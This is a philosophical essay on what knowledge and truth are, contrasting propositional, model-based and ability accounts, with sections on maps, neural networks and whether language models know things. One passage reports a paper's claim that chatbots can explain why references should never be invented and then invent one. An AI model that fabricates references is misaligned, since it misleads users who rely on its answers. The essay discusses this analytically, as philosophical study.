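Ngo thinks it matters whether we use sentences or models, even if the two are closely related. One reason is that most models are very hard to put into sentences, a claim that many philosophers would dispute. He also thinks that reasoning sentence by sentence misleads us when the sentences are only approximately true. For example, it is mostly true that the Earth is a sphere, and exactly true that all radii of a sphere have the same length. Together these imply that a mountain top and a beach are the same distance from the Earth's center, which sounds ridiculous because it would mean that there are no mountains. On the semantic view, the statement about distances is exactly true of the model, and how well the model fits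 the Earth is a separate question.

But the conclusion about the Earth is no less accurate than the first premise. It sounds worse because it makes us think of mountains, which we ignored when we called the planet a sphere. Ngo is right that we need to keep track of how much error we are willing to accept, but a propositional philosopher can do that by stating the permitted error in the sentence.

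### How wrong is a flat Earth?

The shape of the Earth is a good test case because we can measure the errors. In *The Relativity of Wrong*, Asimov (1989) answers a student of literature who had written to him that people in every century think they understand the universe and are always proved wrong. Asimov replies that some were much more wrong than others.

Suppose that we treat the ground as a flat plane that touches the Earth where we are standing. At a distance *d*, the real surface has dropped below this plane by about

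*d*² / 2*R*,

where *R* is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km. Over 1 km the drop is about 8 cm, so a flat model is nearly right. Over 100 km it is about 785 m. The distance is a hundred times greater, but the error is ten thousand times greater, which is why a model can work very well in one valley and fail on an ocean voyage.

A sphere is a much better model, though it is also wrong. By Asimov's figures, the Earth measures 12,755 km across at the equator and 12,711 km from pole to pole. A sphere with the equatorial radius is therefore 22 km too large at the poles, or roughly 0.3%, and one of intermediate size is never off by more than about half of that at sea level. Asimov also calculates that over a mile, a flat surface curves by 0 inches, a sphere of the Earth's size by 8 inches, and the real Earth by 7.973 to 8.027 inches. By this measure, the sphere's greatest error is about 300 times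 smaller than the flat model's. In 1958, measurements from the satellite Vanguard I showed that the bulge is slightly larger south of the equator, but this changed the estimated shape by only yards.

These numbers support Asimov against the student. Each new model corrected a smaller error than the one before, so their all being wrong is no reason to expect scientists to find next century that the Earth is a cube.

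Fit also depends on what a model is for. Someone laying a floor 100 m long can ignore the Earth's curvature, which amounts to a drop of less than a millimetre over that distance. Ngo remarks that a spherical model of the Earth is useful in astronomy and terrible for deciding where to ski. *Maps, models, and representation* (Nguyen and Frigg, 2022) argues that maps represent in the same way as scientific models, and uses this to explain what makes a representation accurate and why accuracy is relative to a purpose.

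Judging a model by its purpose does not make truth a matter of what suits us, because we choose only the purpose. The drop over 100 km is 785 m whatever we prefer. A smooth sphere describes the curve of the Earth's surface better than a flat plane at every distance, so we can call it the truer model of that curve without specifying a purpose. But there may be no overall ranking of models. A hiking map printed on flat paper is better than the sphere for crossing a mountain range and worse for crossing the Pacific. It may be pointless to ask which of these two is truer, though we can say what each gets right.

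Some philosophers conclude that we should call models useful rather than true. Ngo disagrees because he thinks only a theory's success in describing the structure of the world can explain why it predicts so many different things. He ranks general relativity above Newton's mechanics and Newton's above Aristotle's, but thinks none of the three is fully true.

### Churchland's maps in the brain

The philosopher Paul Churchland argued that brains know the world through models that, unlike scientists' models, nobody designed. According to *Brainwork* (2013), he chiefly opposed theories of knowledge that centre on sentences and the logical relations between them, because he thought propositional knowledge was only a small and rather unusual part of knowledge.

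Matthew Brown, a former student of Churchland's, explains the alternative in *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the APA, 2026). A small neural network can learn to sort pictures of faces into male and female. If one of its layers has 60 units, each picture produces 60 activations, which we can treat as a point in a 60-dimensional space. During training, typical male faces come to produce points in one region and typical female faces in another, with ambiguous faces near the border. Churchland regarded this space as a map of the ways faces can differ, and a concept as a region on that map. When the network is given only part of a face, its activations can still fall in the right region, and Churchland thought that much of our reasoning beyond the evidence works this way.

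Much of this view's appeal is its breadth. It applies to animals and infants as easily as to adults, and Churchland extended it to science, where he expected researchers to keep replacing partly correct maps with more accurate ones. Neuroscientists use a related idea. The review *Representational maps in the brain* (2024) compares distances on a town map to degrees of similarity between patterns of neural activity.

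Churchland replaced truth with what he called representational success. Guarini, Chauvin and Gorman explain in *Reflections on Neurocomputational Reliabilism* (2011) that a network's map succeeds to the extent that distances between its points preserve similarities among the things it represents. This is the definition from the example of the four towns, applied to faces.

Guarini and colleagues tested the idea on 89 photographs of faces. They trained one network on 44 of them and another on the other 45. Each network correctly classified about 89% of the photographs it had not seen, but the two grouped the faces quite differently. Two more networks, trained on all 89 photographs, classified every one correctly and could still end up with different maps. It is also unclear how to measure distance on such a map. We measure the distance between the towns in kilometres, but for faces we could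 take the straight line between two points or add up the differences along every dimension, and two faces that are close by one measure may be far apart by the other. Guarini and colleagues conclude that we can call a network reliable because it sorts faces well, without knowing anything about its map.

This is a serious problem for any attempt to define reliability in terms of maps. It is less of a problem for the view that maps explain reliability, because the more a system can do with its map, the fewer forms that map can take. Sorting faces into two groups is easy, so many different maps would work. A robot that only had to say which towns lie to the east could also use a very poor map, but one that had to give all six distances correctly would need a map that matched the region apart from being shifted, turned, flipped or rescaled.

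The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Churchland's 2012 book *Plato's Camera* raises a different objection. Suppose that while walking your dog you meet a colleague, who points out her house. You learn where she lives from a single meeting, whereas Churchland's maps take shape slowly. To store this fact, your brain seems to need a link between a region on its map of faces and a place on its map of the neighbourhood. The reviewers think that such a combination of separate parts is already a sentence in an inner language. Even if they are wrong, Churchland needs to explain how maps store single facts as well as general patterns.

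Brown thinks that Churchland's view applies to language models. Human writing reflects a good deal about the world, so a network trained on it may acquire a second-hand map of the world. He also suggests that, if Churchland is right, the network's activation space is its world model. That would not establish that the model fits the world, since the space could preserve relations among words without preserving relations among the places they name.

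### Degrees of truth or metres of error?

The philosopher Karl Popper tried to define when one theory is closer to the truth than another, for theories made up of sentences. Roughly, he proposed that the closer theory has more true consequences without having more false ones, or fewer false ones without losing any true ones. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently showed that this definition fails for false theories. Suppose that a false theory X implies a truth *t* that Y does not imply. Since X is false, it also implies some falsehood *f*, and therefore the false statement "*t* and *f*". Y does not imply that statement, since it would then imply *t*. So X can't have a true consequence that Y lacks without also having a false one that Y lacks. A similar argument shows that X can't avoid one of Y's false consequences without also losing one of its true ones.

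Comparing a flat Earth with a round one in metres avoids this problem, which is a point in favour of models. But philosophers have since also defined closeness to the truth for propositions, by measuring how similar the situation a proposition describes is to the actual one.

Ngo proposed something like fuzzy truth-values, from 0 for completely false to 1 for completely true, but admitted that he could not define them for models. John Wentworth, another AI researcher, replied that they leave out what matters. If someone says a store is 500 m away and it is actually 540 m away, giving the error as 40 m tells us more than calling the statement 0.9 true. Wentworth argued that many other examples of half-truth come from ambiguity, and that in those cases we want to know which meaning the speaker had in mind. He agreed with Ngo that we should think in large models, but thought a Bayesian could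 do so by interpreting each proposition within a model and assigning probabilities to its possible meanings.

Ngo answered that there may be no fact about what the speaker meant. For example, a friend who says humanity will be extinct in a hundred years may never have considered whether people who had changed themselves into another species would still count as human. Wentworth replied that a Bayesian model can contain uncertainty that no physical fact would remove. The mathematics allows this, but a probability usually measures how unsure we are about a question that has a definite answer. If nothing settles what the friend meant, Ngo has some reason to call the statement partly true instead.

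Abram Demski, who also works on AI, defended fuzzy truth on different grounds. Tarski avoided the paradox of the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", by defining truth for one language in another. Demski wanted an agent that thinks in a single language to be able to ask whether its own thoughts are true. If the liar sentence has the value *v*, its negation has the value 1 − *v*. The two are equivalent, so *v* = 1 − *v*, and *v* must be ½.

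Adding ½ as a third value doesn't solve the whole problem, because "This sentence is either false or half true" cannot consistently be false, half true or true. The logician Jan Łukasiewicz's solution, as Demski describes it, is to allow every value from 0 to 1 and require that a sentence's value never jump when the values it depends on change slightly. A continuous function from this range to itself always leaves at least one point unchanged, so every such sentence can receive a consistent value. However, the language cannot then contain a predicate that applies only to perfect truth, because its value would have to jump at 1. Demski accepts this limitation because he thinks "true" is vague in much the same way as "bald". On his view, the numbers represent only an ordering, as when we say that if Jeff counts as bald then Sid certainly does.

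Demski's argument gives a good reason to take fuzzy truth seriously for sentences about truth, and Wentworth granted him that much. But we can't use it to work out how true a map is. The value ½ for the liar sentence has nothing to do with a store being 40 m further away than someone said. Wentworth's objection seems right for maps and theories, since a list of errors in metres, degrees or seconds is more informative than a single number for truth. But the model-based account doesn't need that number. We can say that a map with an average error of 0.4 km is better than one with an average error of 6.7 km without deciding what fraction of the truth either map contains. When errors are in different units, we have to decide how much each matters, and that depends on what we want the model for.

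### Can anyone compare a map with the world?

The example supplied the true distances used to calculate the average errors for the four towns. In real life, somebody has to measure those distances, and the measurements become part of another map. It may seem that we can only compare maps with other maps, and that calling a belief true just means that it agrees with our own beliefs.

In *The Useful Idea of Truth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, accepts that whenever we judge a belief, the comparison takes place inside our heads. But he points out that our beliefs determine only what we predict, while reality determines what happens. Someone who firmly believes they can fly may step off a cliff, but they will still fall. In less drastic cases, light from an untied shoelace reaches the eye and changes what the brain expects. We can therefore discover that a belief is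 wrong without stepping outside our own minds, because what we experience can differ from what we predicted.

In *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion*, Gordon Worley objects that this still assumes a world behind our experience before we have a standard for judging that assumption. He proposes that a belief is true to the extent that it predicts what we experience. But an example from Yudkowsky counts against this definition. Suppose we send a photon so far into space that the expansion of the universe prevents any trace of it from ever returning. It seems true that the photon continues to exist, although nobody's experience will ever depend on it.

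A reader of Worley's essay used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules, to defend the idea of an objective world. On a large enough grid, some patterns could in principle be thinking creatures. They could never list the state of every cell, but such a list would exist, and they could know a good deal about it, such as which rules it obeyed. Worley replied that the creatures could only infer this from inside their world. That shows they might be mistaken about the list, but not that the list doesn't exist.

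The objection applies equally to propositions on a correspondence theory. To check whether "Snow is white" matches the facts, we have to look at snow, and looking gives us another belief about snow. A deflationist is in a better position, because on that view we can replace "Jane believes that the sky is blue, and that is true" with "Jane believes that the sky is blue, and it is", which doesn't compare her belief with anything. The same move is hard to make for a map, since repeating a map isn't enough to assert it. A defender of the model-based account therefore has to treat fit as a genuine relation between the map and the world. Yudkowsky's answer makes it reasonable to believe that this relation exists and that a model which keeps surviving new tests fits the world to some degree.

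### Betting on models

In 2026, Ngo returned to the problem of measuring truth. In *Towards a formal scientific epistemology*, he looks for an answer in Garrabrant induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It works like a betting market in which computer programs buy and sell bets on whether statements will eventually be proved. The price of a bet serves as the statement's probability, and programs that bet well become richer and have more influence on prices.

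In 2024 Ngo criticised this method for concentrating on propositions. He now thinks he overlooked the traders, which are something like models of the world, and their wealth, which is something like a degree of truth. Traders can also specialise, as scientific theories do. A trader may bet only on the few questions where it has an advantage, whereas a hypothesis in the usual Bayesian scheme has to assign probabilities to everything.

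Ngo acknowledges several problems. Traders earn money only from new results, while scientists also give a theory some credit for explaining what they already knew. The method also has no good way to give an improved theory the credit its earlier version earned. And some traders grow rich without modelling anything. Suppose a bet on *A* costs 60 cents and a bet on "*A* or *B*" costs 55 cents, with each paying a dollar if it wins. A trader can sell the first, buy the second and keep 5 cents. Whenever it has to pay out on *A*, it also collects on "*A* or *B*", so it cannot lose and can profit without estimating how likely either statement is.

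The hardest problem is that traders compete for wealth, whereas models do not compete for truth. If a successful trader divided its money among ten slightly different copies of itself, each would have a tenth of the wealth but be about as accurate as the original. A trader that bets against the majority may also earn more than a more accurate trader that agrees with the majority. Ngo suggests that a model's degree of truth might instead be how far we should trust it to guide our actions, compared with relying on habit, intuition or tradition. This avoids the competition between models, but he has not yet defined it formally.

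One reader objected that wealth matters little in Garrabrant induction, since the proof that the method works allows almost any division of the initial budget. Another pointed out that prediction is an imperfect guide to truth. Astronomers could make Ptolemy's Earth-centred system as accurate as they liked by adding more epicycles, small circles on which they thought the planets moved, so a trader using that system might profit for a long time even though no such circles exist.

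Even if Ngo solves these problems, his proposal will still rely on propositions, because the traders earn their wealth by betting on statements and the market pays out when someone proves a statement.

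## Knowledge as an ability

On the ability account, to know is to be able to do something reliably. Someone could accept every true proposition about the streets of Paris, or have an excellent internal model of them, and still lack the knowledge that matters because they can't use either to reach the Luxembourg Garden. The account began as a view about practical skills such as playing chess, and some philosophers have since extended it to knowledge of facts.

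### Ryle's regress

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946) gave the best-known argument for the account in *Knowing How and Knowing That*. He attacked the view that an action is intelligent only because the person first considers some proposition about what to do. People can also consider propositions intelligently or stupidly, for example by picking a relevant or an irrelevant one. On that view, an intelligent choice of proposition would need an earlier act of considering, which would need another before it, so nobody could ever begin. Ryle compared this to a world without money, in which nobody could get any by borrowing.

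He also imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all, recites them on demand, and still plays badly. Even if he thought of the right maxim at the right moment, he would still have to see that it was the right one and how to apply it to the pieces in front of him. Teaching him a maxim about how to apply maxims would not help, since he would have to apply that one too.

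Ryle thought the same was true of reasoning, and used a puzzle from Lewis Carroll to show this. Suppose a pupil accepts that if it is Monday, the garden is closed, and that it is Monday, but doesn't see that the garden is closed. The teacher adds that if both of those statements are true, the garden is closed. The pupil accepts this too but still doesn't draw the conclusion, and the teacher could go on adding truths forever. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference is being able to take the step, and that no further information can replace this ability. A definition of truth like Tarski's explains why the step can't lead from truths to a falsehood, but someone who accepts the definition must still be able to take the step.

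### Knowing a way to do it

Ryle's distinction was widely accepted for half a century. Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, then argued that knowing how to do something is a case of knowing that something is true, a position called intellectualism. Schwartz and Drayson, in *Intellectualism and the argument from cognitive science*, set out the steps of this argument, which starts from grammar. "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" contains the question "How can Hannah ride a bicycle?" She knows the answer only if there is some way of riding that she knows to be a way for her to ride a bicycle. She may be able to describe it only by demonstrating it and saying "like this", but she still knows a proposition.

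Stanley and Williamson took Ryle's regress to assume that people must contemplate a proposition, as a separate action, each time they use their knowledge. This seems false, because someone who knows that a door opens inwards can push it without thinking about which way it opens. If knowing a proposition is a state, not an act, the regress never starts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* objects that intellectualists cannot appeal to such states without begging the question against Ryle. Still, the regress is a much better argument against the idea that skill consists in consulting propositions than against the idea that it consists in knowing them.

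If someone points to a cyclist and truthfully tells Hannah, who has never ridden, that this is a way for her to ride a bicycle, she learns the proposition but will still fall off. Stanley and Williamson reply that to know how to ride, she must also think of the way of riding under a "practical mode of presentation", which requires complex dispositions. Critics suspect that these dispositions are the ability to ride under another name.

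Pavese, in *Practical Representation*, tries to make the idea less mysterious by comparing the brain's control of movement to an electronic keyboard. One keyboard might require four key presses to play four notes, while another has a red button that plays all four at once. Their commands represent the same tune in different ways, depending on what each keyboard can do in a single step. With practice, people's motor systems also learn to carry out a sequence of movements as one unit, so a beginner and an expert may represent the same task differently. This gives practical representation a definite meaning and some experimental support. But Pavese defines it by a system's most basic practical abilities, and a keyboard does not play a note by knowing a proposition about how to play it. An intellectualist of this kind can therefore agree with Ryle that some abilities come before propositional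 knowledge.

Examples also count against simply equating know-how with ability. A ski instructor may be able to recognise the fastest way down a course, and teach it, without being able to ski it. Carter and Czarnecki explain in *(Anti)-Anti-Intellectualism and the Sufficiency Thesis* that intellectualists have recently relied on the converse kind of case, in which someone has a reliable ability but seems to lack know-how. In one well-known example, a skater is wrong about how to do a jump, but a quirk of her nervous system makes her do it correctly whenever she tries. Ryle himself didn't think success was enough. He later remarked that we don't call a clock intelligent for keeping good time, or a trained seal intelligent for performing its tricks flawlessly. The ability has to include some sensitivity to what counts as doing the thing well.

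### The evidence from amnesia

Some philosophers have looked to cognitive science to settle the matter. In 1953 surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes from a patient known as HM to relieve his epilepsy. Afterwards he could no longer form lasting memories of facts and events. Yet over ten trials he learned to trace the outline of a five-pointed star while seeing his hand and the star only in a mirror. Psychologists came to distinguish declarative memory, which HM could barely add to, from procedural memory, which he still had. If the first is the basis of knowing that and the second of knowing how, then HM could acquire know-how without acquiring the corresponding factual knowledge, and intellectualism is false.

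Stanley has replied that procedural memory could also contain propositions about ways of acting. Schwartz and Drayson answer that this shows at most that procedural memory could be propositional. They add another philosopher's objection that even if it is, it may still be a different kind of knowledge from knowing that Paris is the capital of France. They also complain that intellectualists cite findings about memory and movement that support their view but treat similar findings that don't as irrelevant. Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer later used evidence from memory disorders to argue that skill does depend on propositional knowledge.

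However, the case of HM is weaker evidence against intellectualism than it first appears. Piccinini and Hetherington oppose intellectualism in *Knowing That as Knowing How*, but they reject this argument against it. They note that the brain systems behind the two kinds of memory overlap, and that people usually learn skills partly from instructions. Even complete separation would not refute intellectualism, because procedural memory might follow stored instructions, as a computer does. Jerry Fodor suggested in 1968 that a system that does this knows that those are the operations to perform, even if it can't report them.

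In *Knowing how to*, Navarro (2021) describes Stanley and Williamson's proposal as highly contested and notes that both sides have since developed alternatives. He thinks an account of know-how should do justice to both skill and rationality, and that these demands are hard to reconcile.

### Knowing a fact as a skill

Piccinini and Hetherington reverse Stanley and Williamson's proposal. They hold that knowing a fact is a form of know-how. On their definition, to know that P is to know how to do four things, and to have exercised that know-how:

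1. represent that P;
2. ground the representation in the fact that P;
3. use the representation to guide action with respect to P when needed;
4. store traces of such representations.

A person can know that the garden is in Paris while asleep, because a trace is enough when the representation isn't active. The person also doesn't have to be acting on that knowledge at the time.

Piccinini and Hetherington deny that their account lets people know falsehoods, even though an ability can outlast the circumstances in which one uses it. You can represent that your dog is in front of you even when the dog is elsewhere. They say that you then know how to gain the knowledge that the dog is there, but don't have that knowledge, because having it requires grounding your representation in the dog's actually being there. This keeps the link between knowledge and truth, but it also means that having the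 ability is not enough for knowledge. A reviewer of their paper objected that knowledge would then be the exercise of an ability, or its product, rather than the ability itself. They answer that exercising an ability requires having it, so know-how remains the more basic notion. That seems fair, though it makes their view more like Sosa's, on which knowledge is true belief that results from skill, than the label "ability account" suggests.

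Piccinini and Hetherington call know-how more basic because of how the brain works. If each side may translate the other's terms into its own, the translations never end. Knowing how to ride a bicycle becomes knowing that something is a way to ride, which becomes knowing how to represent that it is, which becomes knowing that something is a way to represent that, and so on. They therefore ask which description fits the mechanism, using a test from Fodor. If a system works by executing stored instructions, it knows that those are the operations to perform. If it has wired itself to perform them, it has only know-how. They argue that networks of neurons gain new capacities by changing their own connections, and that neuroscientists have found nothing in the brain like a processor reading instructions from memory.

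These networks learn to build internal models, which is how the view connects the ability account to the model-based one. If you see a cat on a mat, your brain's model may include the cat's colour, size and posture, the furniture nearby, and a prediction of where the cat will go if someone opens the door. This model can be more or less accurate. If someone asks where the cat is, you extract one piece of information from the model and say "The cat is on the mat", which is true or false. Propositions still have a place in this account, as what we extract from a model when we speak. Piccinini and Hetherington call knowledge explicit when the knower can easily put it into words, and implicit otherwise. Animals and infants can have implicit knowledge, which the propositional account has trouble explaining if it requires sentences in the head.

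Piccinini and Hetherington confine the account to the everyday empirical knowledge that most animals have, and exclude scientific theories and mathematics. It is also unclear how the account applies to a chatbot. A language model, like a brain, gains its capacities by changing its connections during training, so by Fodor's test it would have know-how even though it runs on a computer that executes instructions. But its information about gardens comes from what people have written, whereas the systems Piccinini and Hetherington describe interact with what they represent and get constant feedback. If testimony can ground a person's representation of a city they have never visited, a text might ground a chatbot's representation of a garden, but the text must still depend in some way on where the garden actually is.

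### Instrumental knowledge

L. A. Paul's work with the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim led her to an account that applies more directly to language models. *From task structures to world models* (Yildirim and Paul 2023) distinguishes two kinds of knowledge. A person with worldly knowledge answers by using a world model whose structure matches the world. A system has instrumental knowledge if it responds successfully to an appropriately wide range of prompts, with answers that are often approximately true and relevant.

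They suggest that a language model gains the second kind by inferring what task a text sets. If an article is followed by "TL;DR", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", a summary is likely to come next. A network that detects this can predict the following words better, and can later summarise an article on request. They use translation to show how far this might go without worldly knowledge. A system could translate a story about a flood using relations among words in two languages, without representing how water moves.

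Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It correctly chose the ball on the box in all ten trials. When they replaced the words with "sphere" and "cube", it gave the wrong answer in eight trials out of ten. Someone who imagines the objects sees that the change of words makes no difference. Yildirim and Paul suggest that GPT-4 may instead have compared how plausible the phrases were, which works less well for rarer phrases. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the example illustrates the distinction but may not describe current systems.

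Yildirim and Paul (2023) treat worldly knowledge as a matter of degree. A detailed simulation of physical objects takes a lot of computation, and a coarse one is enough for most tasks, so a system might acquire only as much of a world model as its tasks require. They hold that instrumental knowledge must include some worldly content to count as knowledge in the ordinary sense.

Paul goes further in *Knowledge in Animals and Machines*, published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in January 2026. Her taxonomy of knowers runs from the roundworm *C. elegans* to humans. She assumes that language models lack world models like ours, a premise that some experiments cast doubt on. But she redefines belief and justification so that a language model can still know a fact, such as that a certain garden is in Okayama, Japan.

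The argument still treats propositional knowledge as requiring truth, belief and justification, but changes what counts as belief and justification. It must still be true that the garden is in Okayama. If believing this required locating the garden on an inner map of Japan, a system without such a map could not believe it. Belief must therefore require less, so that a system can have it because of how it processes the question and produces its answer. If justification required seeing reasons for the answer, the system might not meet that condition either, so justification has to come from reliability instead. A person and a language model could then know the same proposition in very different ways, much as people can add two numbers on paper or in their heads.

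Paul's account thus differs from the propositional account more in what it requires for knowledge than in what it counts as known. It conflicts more sharply with the model-based account, because it allows knowledge where there may be no internal model of the relevant part of the world.

### Thermostats and lookup tables

One objection is that this account attributes knowledge too easily. A thermostat reliably turns on the heating when a room is cold, so it might count as knowing that the room is cold. Whether it does depends on what the account requires besides reliable success. A simple thermostat fails Piccinini's test of working without signals from the target, because its metal strip responds only to the present temperature. A thermostat that learned how quickly a particular house cools, and used this to heat the house before the owner came home, would come closer to passing. That result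 does not seem absurd, because the thermostat would have a small internal model of the house.

Instrumental knowledge depends more on breadth. A thermostat has one task and two responses, and could not answer a differently worded question about the temperature. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* similarly argues that we can predict a chess computer's moves by treating it as having beliefs, but that these "beliefs" concern only the game, while the belief-like states of language models range much more widely. Breadth comes in degrees, so there may be no sharp line between a system that knows a little and one that knows nothing, and the same difficulty arises for simple animals such as roundworms.

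A harder case is a lookup table that lists questions with a correct answer beside each. If it includes "Where is the garden?" but not "Which city is the garden in?", it will fail when someone rewords the question, so it lacks the required breadth. Suppose instead that the table covers every possible question. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even if only one string in a trillion trillion made sense, the table would need 10⁵⁶ entries. No language model works this way. Yildirim and Paul note that a model has too few weights to memorise its training text, so it has to compress what it learns.

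The imaginary table still matters in principle. If reliable answers over a wide enough range are sufficient for knowledge, the table knows everything it lists. A defender can accept this or add a condition on how the system produces its answers. The second option seems better to most people who think the table only records what somebody else knew. But any such condition makes it relevant how the system works internally, so an account that mentions only success is incomplete.

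A reliability condition excludes a single lucky guess and an answer that changes when the user rephrases the question. It also excludes a chatbot that answers "Okayama" whenever someone asks about a Japanese garden. The chatbot will be right about this garden, but it doesn't know where the garden is, because it would have given the same answer about one in Kyoto. GPT-4's performance on the boxes and balls is less clear. It was perfectly reliable for one wording and unreliable for the other, so whether it knew the answer depends on whether we count these as one task or two. The same choice arises in reliability theories of justification.

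*LLMs don't know anything*, by Goddu, Noë and Thompson, rejects the whole approach. They argue that a map does not know the way home and an abacus is not good at arithmetic, because these are tools people use for their own purposes, and that a language model likewise performs our tasks and has none of its own. They also deny that prediction can amount to understanding causes. Someone who repeatedly sees green, yellow and red light appear on a wall can predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside is producing the sequence, or what would stop it. The term "instrumental knowledge", they point out, usually means an animal's grasp of how its own actions change what happens.

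The comparison with a map is weaker for a system that acts. A delivery robot that uses a map of four towns to plan a route, drives it and corrects its mistakes does more than the map, which does nothing by itself. Whether the robot has purposes of its own is a separate question, since one could reasonably say that it knows the way while carrying out someone else's errand. The argument about causes is stronger against a network that has only learned to predict text. Developers now also reward models for results, such as writing a program that passes a test. This gives training some of the connection between action and outcome that Goddu and colleagues ask for, though it doesn't show that the model understands why its program worked.

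In *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know*, a master's thesis from the University of Vienna, Thalmann (2026) defends a position between these two. Thalmann argues that a neural network has a thin kind of know-how within the domain it was trained for, but lacks the richer kind that people acquire by taking part in a practice and answering to others for their mistakes. On this view, most of the credit for the network's competence belongs to the people and institutions that train, test and correct it.

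### When answers and behaviour come apart

Ryle's chess player could state all the maxims without acting on them. *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots* argues that every current chatbot is in a similar position. The paper accepts that chatbots have knowledge in the loose sense in which a textbook contains it, because they answer many questions correctly, but denies that they base their conversational behaviour on this knowledge. For example, a chatbot might explain why one should never invent a reference, and then invent one. According to the paper, the gap is most conspicuous in ethics, and further training meant to improve behaviour can widen it.

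People also fail to act on what they know, as Ryle noted when he asked how someone can know moral maxims and still misbehave. The paper holds that these failures are occasional in people, whereas in chatbots the connection between knowledge and action is missing altogether and more data will not supply it. This claim is hard to reconcile with the paper's view that grammar, truth-telling, logic and ethical conduct are patterns in text, each building on simpler ones, and all learnable in principle. These patterns even include the ways a rational speaker's actions agree with the speaker's stated aims. If that agreement is learnable, training should be able to narrow the gap between what a chatbot says and what it does. A defender of the paper could reply that the chatbot would then only be imitating someone who acts on knowledge. The dispute would then be about what causes chatbots' behaviour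 rather than how well they behave.

Piccinini and Hetherington's third condition for knowledge requires a representation to be able to guide action, so a chatbot whose stated facts never influenced anything else it did would not know them. An account based on instrumental knowledge counts answering questions as one of the tasks. A chatbot that reliably says where the garden is could therefore know that much, even if it then planned a trip to the wrong city, although the failure would count against the breadth of its knowledge.

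Neuroscientists test whether a brain state guides action by suppressing or stimulating it and observing what the animal does. Researchers can similarly alter a network's activations so that it places the garden in Kyoto. If its train bookings and walking directions change along with its answer, the same information was guiding all three.

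## Whether a map or model can be restated in sentences

If researchers make a network place the garden in Kyoto, a defender of the model-based account would say that they have changed the network's model of Japan. A defender of the propositional account would say that the network now accepts a different proposition, that the garden is in Kyoto. The two defenders may be describing the same change in different words. If we could write out every internal model as a list of propositions, the two accounts might differ only in notation.

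A representation's content is what it represents about the world, and its format is how it is built. A street plan and a page of directions can both show that the garden is south of the river, so they share some content but differ in format.

### Maps as sets of possible worlds

The quickest way to give a map propositional content is to treat a proposition as a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way things could be. On this view, the proposition that the garden is on the left bank is the set of all worlds in which the garden is on the left bank, and it is true if the actual world is one of them. A map of Paris also fits some possible worlds and not others, so we can treat its content as the set of worlds it fits.

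In *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, Camp (2018) accepts that a map's content can be restated in sentences. She even allows that someone could recover a map from an extremely long sentence giving the colour of every tiny square on it. But if everything that can be true or false has propositional content by definition, then maps have it trivially. We would still have to explain why people use maps and sentences so differently, and the explanation would have to appeal to their formats.

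Sets of worlds are also too coarse for some purposes. Every mathematical truth holds in every possible world, so on this view all mathematical truths are the same proposition. Anyone who knew that two plus two is four would then know them all. Philosophers who treat propositions as what people know therefore often give them an internal structure, which maps may or may not share.

Even the content of a map may be more than a set of worlds. Greenberg's *Map Semantics and the Geography of Meaning* argues that a map is accurate only relative to a viewpoint, which includes a time, a position and a direction. Most maps show the land from directly above and leave out height. Suppose a map shows one hut 300 m from a hiker and another 450 m from her. If the first hut is 400 m below her and the second is level with her, the straight-line distances are 500 m and 450 m, so the hut that looks further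 away on the map is actually closer. The map is still accurate, because it represents only horizontal distances. Anyone who restates it in sentences has to know this and write "300 m away horizontally".

### A hundred towns

Suppose a delivery robot's map stores two coordinates for each of 100 towns, or 200 numbers in all. Stating the distance between every two towns would take 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 sentences. If surveyors discover that one town is 3 km further east than they thought, they can correct the map by moving one marker. Barring coincidences, this changes the town's distance from each of the other 99, so someone correcting the list would have to rewrite 99 sentences and could easily miss a few. The list might then imply that three towns are 10, 10 and 50 km apart, which is impossible and couldn't be drawn on a flat map. Camp thinks the contrast between maps and sentences is especially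 clear when new information arrives, as it does here.

However, a propositional philosopher can replace the 4,950 sentences with a hundred like "Town 37 is 120 km east and 45 km north of the depot", which contain the same information. The distances follow by Pythagoras's theorem, and correcting one town's position means changing one sentence. Pratt proposed a similar analysis of maps in 1993. Camp objects that the hundred sentences give the distances only to someone who works them out, whereas a map makes them directly available.

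But the robot's map is stored as a list of number pairs, one for each of the hundred towns, so it is hard to say whether the robot has a map or a hundred sentences. Camp allows that a computer can contain a map if changing one element automatically changes all the relations it represents. A robot that calculates distances from the current coordinates as needed seems to qualify. A robot that had calculated all 4,950 distances in advance would not, since it could go on using an old distance after someone corrected a town's position. A test could therefore tell the two robots apart even if they started with the same information about the towns. This makes the difference in format real, but the difference lies in how the robots use the numbers.

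### Four features of propositional structure

To show that maps lack propositional structure, Camp needs a definition that covers more than sentences without covering everything that can be true. She compares several theories of how the parts of a proposition combine and finds four features that they share:

1. Digital: each step combines a small number of separate items, usually one or two.
2. Universal: a very wide range of items can be combined.
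3. Asymmetrical: the items play different roles, or the order of combination matters.
4. Recursive: the result of one combination can go into another of the same kind.

She mentions seating charts as a very simple kind of map. One such chart might have two rows of three seats, with Ann, Ben and Carla in front and David, Eva and Femi behind them.

The chart is digital in one respect, since each step in making it puts one name on one seat. But once all six names are in place, it also represents where the two people in each of the 15 possible pairs sit relative to each other. For example, nobody has to add that Femi is behind Carla. This is why Camp calls maps holistic.

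The chart can't express everything that sentences can. A sentence can say that Ann is tall, that she owes Ben money or that she was born in Lyon, while putting her name on a seat can only mean that she sits there. We could add a red dot for people who owe money, but placing it on a seat would still show where such a person sits, so we couldn't show only that somebody in the room owes money. Camp argues that this limit comes from the way maps combine their parts, since the markers themselves can stand for almost anything.

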